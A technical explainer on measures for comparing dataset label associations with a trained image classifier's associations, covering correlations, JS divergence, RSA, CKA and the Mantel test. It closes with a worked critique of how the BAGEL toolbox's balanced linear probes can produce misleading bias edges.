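| Dataset and known bias | Correlation for flagged directions | Correlation for other directions |
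|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.163 | 0.124 |

The method clearly found the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, where the network had to detect blond hair, the flagged directions were only slightly more correlated with gender than the rest, and no correlation exceeded 0.4. Judging by its image patches, one flagged direction seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread over too much of the face for a patch to capture it in a single direction.

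They then removed the flagged directions from the activations, without retraining the network, and measured its accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where it did worst.

| Dataset | Original network | Flagged directions removed | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

This is evidence that the networks used the flagged directions, including those with little connection to gender. The evidence is weaker for CelebA, because the results of removing random directions varied widely, with a reported uncertainty of 17.9 percentage points. Removing flagged directions gave mixed results on a third dataset, of coloured digits. In networks trained on the digits without a colour bias, no direction had a bias score above 0.7, but some could still have exceeded the threshold of 0.55 and been flagged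 wrongly.

The CelebA result is a problem for association tables whose columns come from a list of named concepts. The gender column could show a weak association while the network relies on hair length, which is related to gender but has no column. The method of Vitry and colleagues can find such cues, but only if the network makes enough mistakes to analyse. It would find nothing in a network that classified every image in the set correctly, even if the network would misclassify other images.

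## Measures of similarity between two association tables

An association table built from the labels and one built from a model may hold the same values, have values that rise and fall together, rank the concepts in the same order, or only agree on which class each concept goes with. Each kind of similarity needs its own measure, and a model can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

### One dataset and three models

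The class gap here is the share of husky photographs that show a concept minus the share of wolf photographs that do. These are invented gaps for five concepts, in a dataset and in three models trained on it.

| Concept | Data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Forest | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Collar | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
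| Fence | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Model A doubles every gap, and model B adds 0.13 to every gap. Model C more than doubles the gap for collars and shrinks those for snow, forest and grass. The measures defined below give these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean signed difference | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
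| Regression slope | 2 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Regression intercept | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs kept, out of four non-zero gaps | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### Same values

The mean absolute difference is the average distance between matching cells, ignoring direction. For model A it is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0)/5 = 0.13. All three models have this same value, so the measure shows how much a model differs from its data but not in what way.

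Averaging signed differences shows the direction of change, but opposite changes can cancel out. Model A's mean signed difference is only 0.09 because the gap for forest, already negative, became more negative. *How far can bias go?* (2024) uses a signed average to compare a language model's output with its training text. For each occupation, it subtracts women's share in the training data from their share in the generated documents, and it counts a positive average as amplification. A rise from 10% to 20% women in a male-dominated occupation therefore adds to the measured amplification, although it weakens the stereotype. The directional metric described earlier avoids this by reversing the sign for associations that are negative in the data.

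Differences can also be absolute or relative. If the gaps for grass and collars both grow by 0.05, the absolute change is the same, but the relative change, (model − data)/(model + data), is 0.33 for grass and 0.08 for collars. Tokas and colleagues use the relative form in DPA. It helps find associations that the data barely contained. Absolute change is better for estimating how many pictures are affected, since both gaps grew by five pictures in every hundred.

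### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, by how far each is from their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Some researchers, including Chorna and colleagues, report its square root, which makes small differences look larger.

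JS divergence doesn't work on class gaps, which can be negative. It works on concept probabilities within a class, such as P(snow | husky), but these need not sum to 1, because one photograph can show both snow and a collar while another shows neither. One solution is to treat each concept as its own yes-or-no distribution, such as 30% snow and 70% no snow, and average the divergences. Another is to normalise, dividing each probability by the total for the class. Suppose a model doubles every probability for huskies:

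| Concept | Data | Model | JS for this concept alone | Data, normalised | Model, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Collar | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The average divergence per concept is 0.069, but the divergence after normalising is zero. Normalising can also create differences. If the model had doubled only the probability for collars, the normalised value for snow would have fallen from 0.375 to 0.25, even though the probability for snow had not changed. The per-concept version is therefore better for studying amplification, and a paper that reports JS divergence needs to state which version it used.

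Neither version shows whether associations are stronger in the data or in the model, since swapping the two leaves the result unchanged. JS divergence also gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0 to 0.10 gives a divergence of 0.052, about seven times the divergence for a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

### Same pattern

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each concept's gap in the model is plotted against its gap in the data:

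r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a gap in the data, y is the matching gap in the model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Multiplying every gap by the same positive number or adding the same number to each doesn't change r, so models A and B both score 1. A correlation of 1 therefore doesn't show that a model has reproduced the associations in its data. "How far can bias go?" reports a correlation alongside its average difference, which is a sensible combination.

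The regression line, y = intercept + slope × x, distinguishes A from B. A has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0, so it amplifies in proportion to the original gap. B has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.13, so it shifts everything towards huskies.

The slope equals r multiplied by the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the data's. A slope of 1 can therefore come from a model whose gaps vary twice as much as those in the data but correlate with them at only 0.5. A single concept can also determine the slope. Model C's slope of 1.54 suggests amplification, although C weakened three of the four non-zero associations. Excluding collars lowers the slope to 0.27.

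R² is the share of the variation in the model's gaps that the data's gaps account for. After fitting a regression line, it is the square of r, which is 1 for A and B and 0.63 for C. But some researchers calculate it without fitting a line, using the data's gaps directly as predictions of the model's:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − x)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

That gives 0.65 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.51 for C. This version penalises shifts and changes of scale, and it can be negative.

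With two classes, the choice of rows also affects the correlation and slope, even though the wolf row mirrors the husky row. Model B adds 0.13 to each gap in the husky row and subtracts 0.13 from each gap in the wolf row, so the shift is uniform within each row but not across both. Including both rows lowers B's correlation from 1 to 0.91 and raises its slope from 1 to 1.41.

### Same order and same signs

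Rank correlations use only the order of the concepts. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of concept pairs that the two tables put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three models rank collars highest, then snow, grass, fences and forest, as the data do, so they score 1 on both measures.

If a model moved collars from first place to last and kept the other four in order, six of the ten pairs would still be in the same order. Kendall's correlation would be (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 and Spearman's would be 0, because a single large move lowers Spearman's more. Rank correlations are useful for deciding which associations to investigate first. They don't measure amplification, and swapping two nearly equal gaps counts as much as swapping two very different ones if the ranks change in the same way.

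Sign agreement is the share of concepts associated with the same class in both tables. Model B matches the data on three of the four signs, because forest is associated with wolves in the data but with huskies in B. All the gaps in B differ from those in the data by the same amount, but the difference for forest may matter most. Someone relying on the gap in the data might add images of huskies in forests to the training set, which could strengthen B's association of forests with huskies. Fences have a gap of zero in the data, so they have no sign to compare, and the signs of gaps close to zero may be due to chance.

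### Thresholds and the F1 score

Another way to compare tables is to count a concept as present in a class if its probability reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The F1 score then measures how well the concepts present in the model's table match those present in the data's table.

With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 in the data and 0.51 in the model count as a disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as an agreement. If these are the only two concepts, one passes the threshold in the data and both pass in the model, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is below 1 entirely because of the 0.02 difference, and the much larger difference of 0.48 does not affect it.

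F1 also excludes concepts that fall below the threshold in both tables. For both huskies and wolves, the share of photographs with snow is below 0.5 in the labels and in network D's predictions, so F1 would not reflect D's amplification. Calculating F1 at several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the threshold, but the original probabilities contain more information than any set of F1 scores.

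### When the two tables use different scales

Label associations are usually proportions, while many measures of representations are not. Suppose an embedding test gives differences in cosine similarity of 0.02 for snow, −0.01 for forest, 0.03 for collars, 0.005 for grass and 0 for fences. The correlation with the data is 1, so the pattern is the same, but the slope of 0.1 doesn't mean that the network has weakened the associations to a tenth of their original strength. A cosine difference of 0.02 might be large for that layer, and the table doesn't show what cosine difference would correspond to a gap of 20 percentage points.

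Dividing each table by its own standard deviation doesn't help, because giving both tables the same spread removes any amplification and makes the slope equal the correlation. Spearman's correlation is often safer than Pearson's because cosine similarity may rise nonlinearly with the strength of an association. Comparing signs requires knowing the neutral value on each scale, which is 0 for a class gap, 1 for lift and 0.5 for a TCAV score.

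Measuring amplification requires both tables to use the same unit. A linear probe can provide one if its outputs are calibrated probabilities, because its average output for a class then estimates the share of that class's photographs that contain the concept. But a snow probe may understate the difference between classes if it detects snow poorly, or overstate it if it partly detects the animal.

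Even when both tables contain proportions, the choice of formula can determine whether a model appears to amplify or weaken an association. If a model raised the share of snow from 30% to 55% for huskies and from 10% to 30% for wolves, the gap would grow from 20 to 25 percentage points, but the odds ratio would fall from 3.86 to 2.85. Researchers should therefore choose the formula before they see the results.

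### Comparing which concepts go together

In a table with many classes, two concepts are associated if the classes that score high on one also score high on the other. For example, snow and sledges might both be common for huskies and malamutes and rare for camels. Correlating every pair of concept columns gives a concept-by-concept matrix. A researcher can calculate one matrix from the data and one from the model, then compare them.

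Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two association tables by correlating the matching entries below their diagonals. Five concepts give ten pairs, so the correlation is between two lists of ten numbers. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented the method as a way to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models, which have no units in common. Comparing the measurements directly would require matching each part of a brain scan to a unit in a network. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing matrices of dissimilarities makes this matching unnecessary. For the same reason, RSA can compare correlations between labels with cosines between concept vectors.

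*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) applies RSA to 180 concepts. For each concept, the researchers averaged a language model's activations and, separately, a brain region's responses over sentences, pictures and word clouds. For each of the two, they calculated 1 minus the Pearson correlation between every pair of concepts, which gave a 180 × 180 matrix. They then took the Spearman correlation between the lower halves of the two matrices. They repeated this for every layer and several ways of averaging, but reported only the best setting for each model, which tends to give higher scores than choosing a setting in advance.

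RSA ignores which class each concept is associated with. If a model swapped huskies and wolves throughout its table, every association would have the wrong sign, but RSA would still give a perfect score because the similarities between concepts would be unchanged. RSA also needs more than two classes. With only two, each concept's column contains two numbers, so the correlation between any two columns is always 1 or −1, unless a column is constant.

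Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similar measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing layers of networks. With X and Y as the two tables, one row per concept and one column per class, and each column shifted to average zero, the simplest version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a single column of class gaps, this is the square of the Pearson correlation. It is therefore 1 for models A and B and 0.63 for C, and it would also be 1 for a model that reversed every association.

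CKA doesn't change when a representation is rotated or its overall scale changes. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties because networks trained from different random starting weights can arrange the same information differently across their units. They rejected measures that are unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, since such measures give the same score to any full-rank representation with at least as many units as examples. But because CKA is unaffected by overall scale, it can't detect uniform amplification. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) includes a simple alternative, the size of the difference between the two matrices. This measure can detect uniform amplification unless the entries are correlations or cosines, which are already unaffected by scale.

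CKA and RSA can also give different results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still differ according to CKA. RSA with Spearman's correlation would give them a perfect score because it compares only the order of the distances. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows that the largest directions of variation dominate CKA, which makes it insensitive to meaningful differences in smaller ones. In an association table, a few strong associations could hide changes in many weak ones.

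Different versions of CKA also give different values for the same pair of datasets, as *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found by adding increasing amounts of noise to artificial data. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that correcting for statistical bias is especially important when there are fewer rows than columns, as there would be with 30 concepts and 1,000 classes.

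These comparisons assume that the columns in the two tables stand for the same concepts. That is easy to ensure for a list of names but not for sparse autoencoder latents learned separately from two models. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that scores such as CKA don't identify which features two systems share. They trained autoencoders to produce matching concepts. With real data, matching the overall distributions of activations did not make the concepts match on individual inputs, but adding matched pairs for as little as 1% of the data did. Two columns with similar averages may therefore stand for different concepts.

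### The Mantel test

The Mantel test measures the significance of the correlation in RSA by shuffling whole concepts. An ordinary significance test would be wrong because each concept appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researcher calculates the correlation between the two matrices, shuffles the concept names in one matrix so that its rows and columns move together, and recalculates the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as high as the original. Five concepts have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008.

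*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* uses a test of this kind. For each pair of locations on a screen, it compares the difference in neurons' responses with the distance between the locations. The researchers shuffled the location labels 1,000 times and counted the correlation as significant if it exceeded 95% of the correlations from the shuffled data.

The test assumes that the concepts are interchangeable if the two matrices are unrelated. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) used examples from ecology that violate this assumption. They simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map, as temperature and the frequency of a gene might, and sampled them at 50 sites. With the strongest smoothness they tried, the test should have given false positives 5% of the time but gave them 25% to 40% of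 the time, and up to 55% with 200 sites. Shuffling breaks up the smooth variation, so the shuffled correlations vary less than those between two smooth but unrelated variables. A common variant that controls for distance had almost the same problem. Both tests worked well when neither variable had any spatial structure.

A list of concepts may contain clusters, such as snow, ice and frost. A significant correlation between the two tables doesn't show that the model learned its structure from the data. A network may represent snow and ice similarly because they look alike, while the labels link them because they occur in the same places. The correlation for an untrained network, or for one trained on other pictures, is therefore a more informative baseline than the correlation after shuffling the concept names.

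### Eigenvectors of co-activation matrices

With thousands of concepts, a single correlation does not show which groups of concepts differ. An eigenvector of a concept-by-concept matrix gives a weight to every concept, and a large eigenvalue means that the concepts with large weights account for much of the matrix. Suppose two matrices cover snow, sledges and grass, and every concept has a value of 1 with itself. Snow has a value of 0.5 with sledges in the first matrix and with grass in the second, and all other entries are zero. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1.5, 1 and 0.5, but the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue combines snow with sledges in the first and snow with grass in the second. The cosine similarity between these two eigenvectors is 0.5.

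In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind between real and generated images. They took 10,000 captioned images from the web and had four image generators produce an image from each caption. They then used a sparse autoencoder to convert every image into activations for 32,000 concepts. For each set of images, they built a co-activation matrix by multiplying the activations of every pair of concepts and summing the products over all the images.

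The matrices for real and generated images had similar numbers of co-occurring pairs and similar eigenvalues. However, many of the pairs in the generated images did not co-occur in the real ones, and the top 100 eigenvectors matched only partly. Comparing eigenvalues alone would not have shown that the generators changed some of the combinations.

Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix after a tiny change in the data, so some of the mismatches may be unimportant. The eigenspace overlap score reduces this problem by comparing the whole space that the main eigenvectors span. The matrices also use raw activations, with no averages subtracted, so the main eigenvectors partly reflect how common each concept is. The autoencoder worked on another network's description of the finished images, so the results concern the generators' outputs, not their internal representations.

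Bohacek and colleagues also compared the generators with one another by correlating how much each over- or underproduced every concept. The correlation was 0.82 between two versions of Stable Diffusion, but the older version's correlation was only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Correlating departures from the data shows whether models share distortions, which correlating the associations themselves would not show, because any two models that roughly follow their data will have similar associations. Since every model is compared with the same set of real images, any quirk of that set affects all the models' departures in the same way and can raise these correlations slightly.

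### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the values? | Mean absolute difference | Whether the associations became stronger or weaker |
| How far apart are the concept probabilities? | JS divergence, per concept | The direction of the change |
| Is the mix of concepts within a class the same? | JS divergence, after normalising | A uniform rise or fall |
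| Does the model amplify in proportion, or shift everything? | Regression slope and intercept, on a common scale | One extreme concept that determines the slope |
| Is the pattern the same? | Pearson correlation or its square | Uniform amplification and shifts |
| Do the data's values predict the model's without adjustment? | R² without fitting a line | Whether errors come from scale, shift or pattern |
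| Is the order the same? | Spearman or Kendall correlation | The sizes of the associations |
| Does each concept go with the same class? | Sign agreement | The sizes of the associations |
| Do the same concepts pass a cut-off? | F1 score | Any change that doesn't cross the cut-off |
| Do the same concepts go together? | RSA or CKA | Which class they go with, and uniform amplification |
| Is the match between two matrices closer than chance? | Mantel test | Why they match, and clusters of related concepts |
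| Which groups of concepts differ? | Eigenvectors of the concept-by-concept matrices | Differences outside the main eigenvectors |

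## A worked case: comparing label and layer associations with BAGEL

BAGEL (Bias Analysis with a Graph for global Explanation Layers) is a toolbox that builds one association table from a dataset's labels and another from each layer of a network trained on that dataset. It then draws the comparison as a graph. Chorna and colleagues released it in July 2025 and tested it on classes including huskies and wolves.

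### How BAGEL fills the two tables

The label table holds the share of each class's images that show each concept, such as P(snow | husky). Two of the five datasets came with concept labels. Chorna and colleagues labelled the other three zero-shot with CLIP, using each concept's name as the phrase to match.

To fill the layer table, BAGEL runs the images through the trained network and records one layer's activations. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a grid of activations, with one value per position in the image. BAGEL replaces each grid with its average, which discards where in the image the channel was active but turns every layer's activations into a list of numbers. It then trains a separate linear probe, a logistic regression, for each concept and layer to predict the concept from that list. Each cell of the table is the average of a probe's outputs over all the images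 of a class.

The probes use "balanced" weights, so the images with a concept count as much in total as those without it. Training also penalizes large weights in the probe itself. Chorna and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for each probe and kept the one with the best average precision in cross-validation.

When CLIP supplies the labels, the probes learn to reproduce CLIP's labels, including its mistakes. If CLIP labels too many wolf pictures as containing forests, the error enters both tables, and they agree.

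### The graph

The graph links each class to its concepts with edges. An edge's colour depends on whether the two values reach a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

| Edge | Share in the labels | Average probe output | Interpretation by Chorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | The dataset and the model share the bias |
| Blue | 0.5 or more | Below 0.5 | The model has not learned a bias in the dataset |
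| Red | Below 0.5 | 0.5 or more | The model has a bias that the dataset lacks |
| Light grey | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The association is weak or irrelevant |

Each of these values describes a single class, like ConceptScope's concept strengths, so a concept equally common in photographs of both animals can get two green edges. The colours are also ambiguous when the graph covers several layers, because under the paper's definitions a concept that is common in the labels and passes the threshold in one layer but not in another is both green and blue. The two published examples avoid this problem because each shows only one layer.

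### Findings on foxes and huskies

Chorna and colleagues tested eight image classifiers, from AlexNet to the much deeper ResNeXt101. They took versions pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets. Two of the datasets each contain a pair of ImageNet classes, huskies and wolves in one and kit foxes and red foxes in the other. The third contains cats and dogs with a deliberate colour bias (white dogs and black cats). The last two are MonuMAI, which covers buildings in four architectural styles, and Derm7pt, which covers skin lesions.

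The fox graph shows the third residual layer of ResNet50, which is not one of the eight networks. Most of its edges are green. The edges for "grassland" and "white underside" are blue, and those for "brown" and "forest" are red. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the model may overemphasise colour and surroundings, possibly because it learned spurious correlations in training.

In the husky graph, from the last dense block of DenseNet121, the edges for "forest", "mountain" and "wood" are red. Chorna and colleagues conclude that the network associates these backgrounds with one of the animals, for example wolves, possibly because it overfitted to the surroundings in its training data. But the labels cover only the husky and wolf photographs, and the network had earlier trained on all of ImageNet, so even a real association with forests could come from data outside the label table.

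They also tracked the probe averages across layers. In a VGG network trained on cats and dogs, early layers gave a mixture of concepts with little relevance to the class. In the last layer, the averages were typically higher for relevant concepts and lower for irrelevant ones. Across four networks, colours and textures were most prominent in early layers and object parts in later ones.

### Why the probe average can equal the label share

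The following analysis, which is not in the BAGEL paper, shows that the probe average may not depend on what the network has learned about the concept. In that case, a red edge would not be evidence of a model-specific bias.

Consider first a snow probe without weights or a penalty. Let yᵢ be 1 if photograph i shows snow and 0 if it doesn't, let aᵢⱼ be the activation of unit j, and let pᵢ be the probe's output. Training minimises

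L = −Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

At the minimum, the derivatives of L with respect to the probe's intercept and to each of its weights are zero, which gives

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) aᵢⱼ = 0 for every unit j

Now suppose that the layer linearly reveals the class, in the sense that some weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant, equals 1 for every husky and 0 for every wolf. Combining the equations above with those same weights leaves only the huskies:

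Σ over huskies (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

The outputs for the 1,000 huskies therefore add up to 300, the number of huskies in snow, and their average is exactly 0.30. Subtracting this equation from the first one gives an average of exactly 0.10 for the wolves. These averages don't depend on how the network treats snow. A probe that can detect only the animal outputs 0.30 for every husky. One that detects snow almost perfectly outputs nearly 1 for 300 huskies and nearly 0 for the other 700, and the average is still 0.30.

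*The Balance Property* (2026) proves the standard result that the average prediction equals the average outcome for a family of models that includes logistic regression. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the two averages are also equal within each value of a categorical input. Here the probe receives the animal as an input, encoded in the activations.

A real layer may meet the condition only approximately. A classifier's last layers should come closest, because training pushes them to separate the classes linearly. A layer with more units than there are photographs will usually meet the condition exactly, because it has enough units to fit any pattern of ones and zeros. The probe can then also memorise the snow labels, and the averages still approach 0.30 and 0.10.

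A penalty makes the match approximate. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that with one common type of penalty, the discrepancy stays within a bound. Chorna and colleagues use a solver called liblinear, whose strength setting, C, was typically 0.1. This solver penalises the intercept as well as the weights, according to *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression*, part of the documentation for the software library scikit-learn. Suppose one unit is 1 for huskies and −1 for wolves, and the other units contain nothing useful. With a squared penalty and C at 0.1, the averages would be 0.304 and 0.110 instead of 0.30 and 0.10. The discrepancy would be larger with fewer photographs or smaller activations.

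An unweighted probe will therefore tend to reproduce the label table on its own training images. Its averages can't show whether the model amplifies or attenuates the label associations, because they would be nearly the same either way.

### What balanced weights do

BAGEL's probes use balanced weights, which change the averages. For two groups, scikit-learn calculates each example's weight by dividing the total number of examples by twice the number in that example's group. With 400 snowy photographs out of 2,000, each snowy one gets a weight of 2,000/(2 × 400) = 2.5 and each snowless one gets 2,000/(2 × 1,600) = 0.625.

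Suppose the layer reveals the animal and nothing about snow, as in network A. The best a probe can do is to give every husky the same output, which is the weighted share of huskies with snow:

(300 × 2.5) / (300 × 2.5 + 700 × 0.625) = 750/1,187.5 = 0.63

The same calculation for wolves gives 250/812.5 = 0.31. Snow appears in 30% of the husky photographs, which is below the threshold, but the probe average for huskies is 0.63, which is above it. BAGEL would therefore draw a red edge between huskies and snow, even though the layer contains no information about snow beyond what the animal implies. The gap between the animals also grows from 20 to 32 points, which looks like amplification.

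In general, if a concept has a share p in one class and π in the whole dataset, a balanced probe that sees only the class outputs

q = (1 − π)p / [(1 − π)p + π(1 − p)]

This is at least 0.5 exactly when p is at least π, so for such a layer, the 0.5 threshold tests whether the concept is at least as common in the class as in the dataset overall. If a concept appears in fewer than half of the photographs in each of two classes, it gets a red edge for the class where it is more common, even if the difference is one photograph.

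Common concepts produce the reverse error. Suppose a bushy tail is visible in 60% of the husky photographs and 90% of the wolf photographs, so its overall share is 75%. For huskies, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.33. BAGEL would draw a blue edge, which supposedly means that the model has not learned the association. For wolves, it gives 0.75 and the edge is green.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the same formula for any weighted classifier of this kind. They tested it on a network that detects pneumonia, using 112,120 chest X-rays. Its scores were calibrated when the two outcomes had equal weight and became less so as the weight on pneumonia rose to 0.9 and 0.99. Reversing the formula restored the calibration. With a weight of β on the positive outcome, a score a becomes

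(1 − β)a / [β + (1 − 2β)a]

For snow, β is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.625) = 0.8, and the correction turns 0.63 back into 0.30. Because the formula is not linear, it has to be applied to each photograph's output before averaging.

Medical statisticians have found the same distortion. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that correcting for imbalance in logistic regression did not improve AUROC but made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome, especially when that outcome was rarer. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a popular way to create extra examples of a rare class, also concludes from independent studies that resampling damages calibration. Neither problem matters much if a probe only has to rank images, but BAGEL treats the outputs as probabilities and compares them with shares.

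### A clearer trace of snow can remove the red edge

The distortion is largest when the layer contains no information about the concept. The table gives the averages for four hypothetical layers, with the husky value first. In the third layer, one cue for snow is right for 80% of the photographs of each animal, both with and without snow.

| What the layer reveals | Unweighted probe | Balanced probe | Edge between husky and snow | AUROC for snow among huskies |
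|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the animal nor the snow | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 | Red, exactly at the threshold | 0.5 |
| Only the animal | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.31 | Red | 0.5 |
| The animal and an 80% cue for snow | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.24 | Red | 0.8 |
| The animal and the snow, perfectly | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 | Light grey | 1 |

As snow becomes easier to read from the layer, the balanced average for huskies falls from 0.63 to 0.30 and the red edge disappears. The graph would show a red edge for a layer that retains nothing of the background, but not for one that encodes the snow perfectly.

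The first two rows also suggest another explanation for the trend that Chorna and colleagues saw in the VGG network. As the class becomes easier to read with each layer, its balanced average rises for concepts that are more common in that class and falls for the others. This would happen even if the network did not use the concepts.

The forests in the husky graph could have the same explanation. If forests appeared in 35% of the wolf photographs and 15% of the husky photographs, a balanced probe that used only the animal's class would output 0.62 for wolves. The published graph would look the same whether the network had detected forests or only recognised wolves, so the colour of an edge is not enough to establish a model-specific bias. This example doesn't show that the published edges are wrong, because the real shares could be quite different and real probes use more than the class.

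### Controls that would make the comparison informative

The simplest change is to train the probes without class weights and check their calibration. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* recommends fitting any correction on data the classifier has not seen, because fitting it on the training data would bias it towards 0 and 1. Calibration would remove the false red and blue edges. But if a probe is calibrated within each class, its average output equals the label share, leaving no difference in the table to interpret. The other controls therefore need a different quantity, such as the AUROC for snow computed separately for huskies and wolves.

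That AUROC has to come from held-out images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings and cars, on a late layer of ResNet50. When trained on 50 images that showed the object and 50 that didn't, every probe classified all of them correctly. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

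Even the 81% probably overstates how well the probes detect the objects themselves. For each object, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 images in which the probe had wrongly detected it, and trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other images without the object. Although none of the training images contained the object, the second probe still detected it with 74% accuracy on average. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. Much of what the original probes had learned was therefore probably the object's usual surroundings.

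An untrained network is a useful baseline here too. For BAGEL, it would also make sense to run the probes on each network after its ImageNet training but before its further training on huskies and wolves. If the AUROC among huskies were the same before and after the further training, that training would not have made snow any easier for the probes to detect. Comparing balanced averages would be misleading, because further training makes the animal easier to detect, which changes the averages even if snow is no easier to detect.

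Shuffling the concept labels within each class tests whether the probe reads anything beyond the class. The earlier version of this control compared AUROCs over both animals together, and it can also check each cell of BAGEL's table:

1. Train the snow probe on part of the photographs. On the rest, record its average output for each animal and its AUROC among huskies and among wolves.
2. Shuffle the snow labels among the huskies and, separately, among the wolves, keeping the number of snowy photographs of each animal the same in both parts.
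3. Retrain the probe on the shuffled labels and record the same figures.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 199, to see how much the figures vary by chance.

If the layer encodes only the animal, the balanced average for huskies will be about 0.63 with both the real and the shuffled labels, and the AUROC within each animal will be about 0.5. In that case, the red edge comes from the label shares and the weights. If the layer also encodes snow, the AUROC will be higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, and the balanced average will usually be lower. If the real AUROC is higher than all 199 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

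The shuffle rules out the animal as an explanation, but not other cues. Huskies in snow are more likely to appear in winter light, and a probe that detected the light would do better than the shuffled-label baseline. The second probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show how well such cues can work.

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information about snow that it encodes. Testing this requires editing the snow out of the photographs or erasing that information from the activations.

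### The recall tests

Chorna and colleagues also compared BAGEL with TCAV and a sparse autoencoder. For each dataset, they took the five concepts most strongly biased towards a class in the labels and measured recall, the share of these five that a method also ranked among its top concepts. They tested two versions of BAGEL, one based on the F1 score and one on JS divergence.

The results below are averages over the eight networks, using the best block of layers in each. The chance figures, which are not from the paper, are based on picking five concepts at random from the published list, so the expected recall is five divided by the number of different concepts. "Best of five" is the expected recall of the best of five independent random sets of five concepts, one set for each of five blocks.

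| Dataset | Concepts | Chance, one pick | Chance, best of five | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder | BAGEL, F1 | BAGEL, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 19 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 19 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| MonuMAI | 15 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
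| Derm7pt | 21 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Choosing the best block considerably raises the recall expected by chance. The blocks of one network are not independent, so the appropriate baseline is somewhere between the two chance columns. For cats and dogs, the recall of BAGEL's F1 version is not far above this range, and the recall of its JS version is below it.

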